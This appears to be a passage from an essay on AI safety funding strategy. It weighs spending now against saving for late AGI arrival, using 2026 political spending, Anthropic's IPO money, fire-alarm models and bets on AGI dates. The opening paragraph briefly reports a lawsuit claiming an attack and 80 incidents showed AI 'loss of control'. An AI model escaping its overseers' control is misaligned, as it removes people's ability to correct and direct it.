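If developers shut safety advocates out, the advocates could still seek influence through governments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, claiming that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. It also interprets OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord as an admission that political pressure forced it to act. But Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The accord did not say how companies should carry out independent reviews, so OpenAI could set most of the terms. A law could set those terms instead, but the organisations that want one have to compete for influence over legislators.

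That competition has become expensive. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a political funding group that favours stricter regulation of AI, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 congressional elections. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Public First's spending on those elections alone was more than a third of the $167 million that Cook and Corlouer estimated for all spending on influence between 2015 and 2022.

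Some of this money achieved little. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent nearly twice as much on that race as Leading the Future, but Bores lost. Public First did better elsewhere, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats, so neither record shows how much influence the money bought.

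Influence can also become cheaper, and public opinion made it so between the spring and autumn of 2026 for anyone seeking stricter AI rules. By the general election, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races by late October, according to Sledge. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the company's employees protested. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

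This helps a funder who spends while opinion is on her side, but she can't count on the same conditions in 2036. They might be better if public concern keeps growing, or much worse if AI companies become richer and voters turn to other subjects. It is also much easier to block a federal law than to pass one, according to NDTV Profit, because a bill needs the support of both houses of Congress and the president's signature. An organisation that wants new rules therefore needs time to build broad support, while its opponents need only enough influence to stop a bill.

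Public First's record is also an imperfect guide to what independent funders can achieve. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. The candidates Public First supports may favour the kind of regulation that Anthropic finds acceptable. A funder who wants stricter rules than the companies do may have to pay for her own influence.

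The evidence from 2026 supports buying influence early more than it supports saving. Access to developers depends on relationships that fade and that money can't quickly replace, and political influence is expensive even when voters are sympathetic. A funder who still wants to bet on late arrival should keep paying for influence and save only the money meant for research. This would be a smaller bet than the one in Cook and Corlouer's example, because she could no longer let her influence decline while she waits.

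## What saved money can still buy

A funder who saves in case AGI arrives late may not lose everything if it arrives early. She could spend the money after a fire alarm (a clear warning that AGI is about to arrive) or find uses for it after AGI arrives. Saving is a pure bet on late arrival only if neither option works.

Suppose a dollar spent now does one unit of good if AGI arrives early, and a saved dollar does *a* units in the same case. A funder who gives 70% to early arrival should save if

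lead of saving under late arrival > (0.7/0.3) × (1 − *a*).

If the saved dollar is useless under early arrival, it has to do 2.33 units more good than the spent dollar under late arrival. If it is half as useful as the spent dollar under early arrival, it has to do only 1.17 units more good under late arrival.

### Spending after a fire alarm

In the 2022 spending model, the funder learns from a fire alarm exactly how far away AGI is, then spends part of her money at a constant rate until it arrives. Cook and Corlouer found that spending 10% of her capital over six months raises *U*, the model's discounted chance of success, by 36% compared with having no alarm. Spending 20% over a year raises it by 56%. From their standard value of 0.317, *U* would rise to about 0.43 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

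Cook based the six months on how far a reckless company might trail a careful one that has built AGI but is holding it back. His 90% range runs from one month to two years. He assumed the funder could spend only 10% of her money in that time because she might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell investments and make payments fast enough.

In these results, an alarm raises the best spending rate before it goes off. This is probably because last-minute money buys very little more research, so the alarm mostly increases the value of research funded earlier. Cook gave last-minute spending an exponent of 0.05, so ten times as much money buys only 12% more research. Doubling the research that already exists increases last-minute output by 23%, because the few people able to do useful work at that point can build on it.

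Different inputs could reverse the effect. Cook's later Monte Carlo simulation also allowed for spending after an alarm, and he expected the best rates would have been higher without that option.

The percentages are unreliable because they depend on the units error that Philip Trammell pointed out. Measuring money in dollars instead of millions of dollars increases ordinary research in the model 63-fold but last-minute research only about 7-fold. Last-minute spending then looks nine times less productive relative to ordinary research, although only the units have changed.

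A real alarm would also be less clear than the one in the model. METR's November report on Anthropic is the closest to an alarm so far, and the forecasters who took it most seriously gave only a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. A funder who acts on such a report may spend her savings years too soon, but if she waits for certainty, she may never spend them. Suppose she has a 40% chance of recognising the alarm in time, and each dollar then does half as much good as a dollar spent today. A saved dollar is then worth 0.2 units if AGI arrives early, which lowers the required lead only from 2.33 to 1.87.

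### Buying AI labour in the last months

Cook expected poor returns on money spent after an alarm because people might panic, companies might shut out outsiders, and the most useful research might happen only in secure laboratories. Money may also motivate people less if they think AGI is months away. But he also saw advantages in spending then, because everyone would know what AGI looks like, more people would take safety seriously, and funders could carry out plans they had prepared or take risks that would previously have damaged their reputations.

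Paid AI labour, which needs no recruiting or training, could make last-minute spending much more useful. If it raised the exponent relating last-minute research to spending from 0.05 to 0.3, ten times as much money would buy twice as much research instead of 12% more.

However, the funder would need a company willing to sell her the labour, and she would need people who could tell good safety research from bad. Both are easier to arrange before the alarm, so she would have to spend some of the money early to make the rest useful. For example, she could sign contracts for computing power and test ways to check AI-written research.

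Forethought expects a long period of controllable AI labour mainly if AGI arrives late, because takeoff would then probably be slower. If that is right, AI labour strengthens the case for saving mostly by making money more valuable in those later scenarios, and it does less to protect the saver if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028.

### Money left over after AGI

Michael Dickens's 2021 model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gives donors a reason to hold money back even if they know that no alarm will come. If AGI goes well, they receive a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital, and if it kills everyone they receive nothing. They therefore maximise

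probability of success × log(capital left when AGI arrives).

This objective helps explain why the model's best spending rate peaks at only 3% a year if the median AGI date is 2050, and at 5% if it is ten years away. If the median is 100 years away, the best plan in the model is for donors to spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Every dollar donors spend on safety makes a good outcome less valuable to them, because they have less left to spend. A model that counts only success leaves out this loss. Dickens drafted a model like this but replaced it because he thought it made the question trivial, since donors who can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it.

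How strongly his model favours saving depends on what survival is worth apart from the donors' own money. Suppose donors with $100 million can spend $50 million for a 40% chance of success or $90 million for a 50% chance. With money measured in millions of dollars, spending $50 million scores 0.4 × log 50 = 1.56, and spending $90 million, which leaves $10 million, scores 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15, so they should spend the smaller amount. With money measured in dollars, the scores are 7.1 and 8.1, so they should spend the larger amount. Changing the unit adds about 13.8 to the value of every successful outcome, which amounts to assuming that survival is very good even for donors with little money left.

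Most people who fund AI safety care far more about whether AGI goes well than about how much money they have left afterwards. Their calculation should therefore include a large value for survival itself, which raises the recommended spending rate towards that of a model that counts only success. Dickens's low spending rates make more sense for donors with other important uses for their money.

Nobody knows whether charitable money will still matter after AGI. Dickens suggests that this money might give a friendly AGI a useful head start, or that AGI might change the economy so much that earlier wealth becomes irrelevant. Leftover money would probably be most useful if people still had to bargain over how to use the world's resources, and least useful if AGI made everyone rich or a small group took control.

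His model also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research instantly. This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a donor with billions and no researchers to fund would be too late.

### The new money of 2026

Cook and Corlouer started their funder with $4 billion in 2022. The main change since then is the rise in the value of Anthropic, whose founders and early employees include many people interested in effective altruism. The company went public on 19 November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the company at $1.5 trillion at flotation, and the 80% of their equity that its seven founders have promised to give away at $112 billion.

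In October, Anthropic promised at least 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* gives TechCrunch's estimates for this fund and for employees' donations, which Anthropic tops up with its own shares.

| Source of money | Estimated value | Use |
|---|---|---|
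| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Charity |
| Public-benefit fund | $80 billion | Research and other work to spread AI's benefits |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion | Charities the employees choose |
| Company's additions to employees' gifts | $53 billion | Added to those gifts |

The first figure is based on the flotation price of $83 a share, and the fund's value is based on about $95. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion is the sum of the last three rows, so it leaves out most or all of the founders' $112 billion.

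Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The public-benefit fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and the fund may also make direct payments to groups of people. In 2022, Cook assumed that 15% of the effective altruism community's money would go to AI safety. The same share of the other three sources would be about $28 billion, seven times the starting capital he assumed. The true figure could be far lower if donors choose other causes, break their promises or hold shares that lose value.

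Money on this scale would make the model's spending rates hard to follow. Coefficient Giving spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. The range that did best in Cook's simulation starts at 4% a year, which for $28 billion would be about $1.1 billion, or 14 times the 2021 figure. The model's lowest rate for a 2030 median is 25%, which would be $7 billion a year. Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it wants to spend faster because it expects more money.

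Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some may put them in funds that distribute the money gradually. A donor worried about AGI in 2027 therefore cannot count on most of the new money arriving in time, even if every pledge is sincere.

### Why later donors reduce the value of saving

A donor who saves today will spend alongside everyone who becomes rich in the meantime. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, if the field's yearly spending on research grows fivefold, an extra dollar buys only about a third as much research as it does now. A saved dollar would have to triple to buy as much research as a dollar does today. At the 8.5% return they assume for the long run, that takes about 14 years, or about 20 years to make up for a tenfold growth in spending.

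Cook and Corlouer tried adding new donors to their model and doubted that this would change their recommendations much. But the funder in their model controls all the money, including whatever new donors bring. New donors should matter much more to a small donor, because they will soon be able to fund the projects she is saving for, while few people can fund projects this winter.

She can also spend money now to make later money more useful. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent this year building a supply of cheap phones so it can grow quickly if donations rise. In AI safety, the equivalent would be training grant-makers and starting organisations that can expand in 2027.

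However, the new donors might not come. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's money led people to leave their jobs and start AI safety organisations, and within months it was gone. In case that happens again, a donor has good reason to save enough to fund the best organisations through a bad year or two. She needs this reserve whether AGI arrives early or late.

Some projects may also stay short of money no matter how rich Anthropic's employees become. People who work at an AI company, or whose wealth depends on its shares, may be unwilling to fund campaigns to slow the company down or evaluators who must be independent of it. Independent donors could reasonably save for this work.

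Saving could also be worthwhile if later donors' spending moves AI safety from the flat lower part of the success curve to the steep part. A saved dollar would then buy less research, but that research could raise the chance of success more. A donor who saves for this reason has to believe both that early success is nearly hopeless and that other donors' billions will bring success within reach but not secure it.

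### Savings in AI shares

A saver's choice of investments affects which arrival date she is betting on. Forethought expects shares in today's leading AI companies to be worth most if timelines are short. If timelines are longer, interest in AI could collapse or other companies could overtake today's leaders.

Anthropic's valuation rose sharply in 2026, when many forecasters moved their AGI dates closer. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* puts it at $380 billion in February, and Anthropic (2026) announced a valuation of $965 billion in May. On 3 December it was $1.62 trillion, more than four times the February figure, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026).

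A long period of slow progress could be very bad for Anthropic's shares. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 under contracts it has already signed, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure. Its revenue is running at about $81 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, it would total only about $340 billion through the end of 2030, less than these contracts alone will cost.

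So a funder who holds AI shares while she waits for late arrival is making two bets that partly cancel out. Suppose AI shares would leave her with $400 million if AGI arrives early and $50 million if it arrives late, while a broad portfolio would leave her with $100 million and $200 million. If AGI arrives late, the broad portfolio gives her four times as much money, which buys about 50% more research if she spends it in a single year. If AGI arrives early, the AI shares give her four times as much, but this buys only 7% more research at Cook's exponent for last-minute spending, so she should sell the AI shares.

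The answer changes if she can turn money into useful AI labour after an alarm. If the exponent is 0.3 in both cases, the fourfold advantage is equally useful whenever AGI arrives, so someone who thinks early arrival is 70% likely should prefer the AI shares. But she would need to sell them within months, quite possibly while every other AI safety funder was selling them too. Anthropic's share price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in its first seven trading sessions, enough to move the value of the public-benefit fund's stake between about $63 billion and $98 billion.

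Coefficient Giving's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic and moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Most of the expected new money is also in Anthropic shares. The field will therefore be richest if AGI arrives early, when it has the least time to spend the money, and could be much poorer if AGI arrives late. This is a good reason for donors who want to fund long projects to sell early and spread their investments.

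### Private savings and bets on AGI dates

One couple who think AI will probably end in disaster sold their OpenAI equity in 2025, reasoning that if they are still alive in 2040 to spend the money, the shares will probably have become worthless for one reason or another. They also had doubts about the company, but they mostly weighted each outcome by their chance of surviving it.

Weighting payoffs by the chance of surviving to spend them can reverse an investment decision. Suppose an investor could sell her AI shares today for $100,000, or keep them and have $500,000 if AGI arrives early and $20,000 if it arrives late. If early arrival has a 70% chance, the shares are worth $356,000 on average. But if she has a 5% chance of surviving early arrival and a 90% chance of surviving late arrival, they are worth about $75,000 on average in the cases where she survives, so she should sell. If her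 chance of surviving early arrival were above about 8%, she should keep them, at least if each extra dollar is equally useful to her.

This reasoning does not apply to a charitable funder. The investor wants money in futures where she is alive to use it, but the funder wants money wherever it can change whether people survive. The same person could sensibly sell the AI shares in her pension and keep some in a charitable fund to be spent in the last months before AGI. Selling the shares also does not make survival more likely, so one of the couple has joined a protest against the AI race.

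Bets on early AGI have the same problem as the shares. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that such a bet ties up money until the winner is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters to her. Someone who expects AGI soon would do better to spend more on herself now. The essay concludes that interest rates are not a reliable guide to what investors believe about AGI, so a funder cannot rely on the market to estimate the chance that AGI arrives late.

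The usual solution is for the person who expects a catastrophe to receive money now and repay more later if it hasn't happened. Suppose she gives it a 50% chance within ten years, the other person gives it 5%, and both could earn 8.5% a year elsewhere. For $100 today, she should be willing to promise up to about $452 in ten years, and he should accept anything above $238. But if he thinks that, even without a catastrophe, she is only 50% likely to repay him, he needs at least $476, which is more than she should promise. She could reassure him by setting the repayment aside, but then she couldn't spend it, which was the point of the bet. Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan is mainly symbolic for this reason.

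Even people who trust each other may struggle to agree on terms. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, a commenter asks the proposer of a bet what timeline would make someone indifferent to it, since only people with longer timelines should accept. The proposer hopes to find terms that appeal to both sides, even if both have to rely on intuition to judge them. One possibility is for the person with long timelines to offer work instead of money. He could spend the next five years on urgent AI safety research, which would help the person who expects AGI soon while it can still make a difference. If AGI hasn't arrived after those five years, she could give part of her income to causes he prefers.
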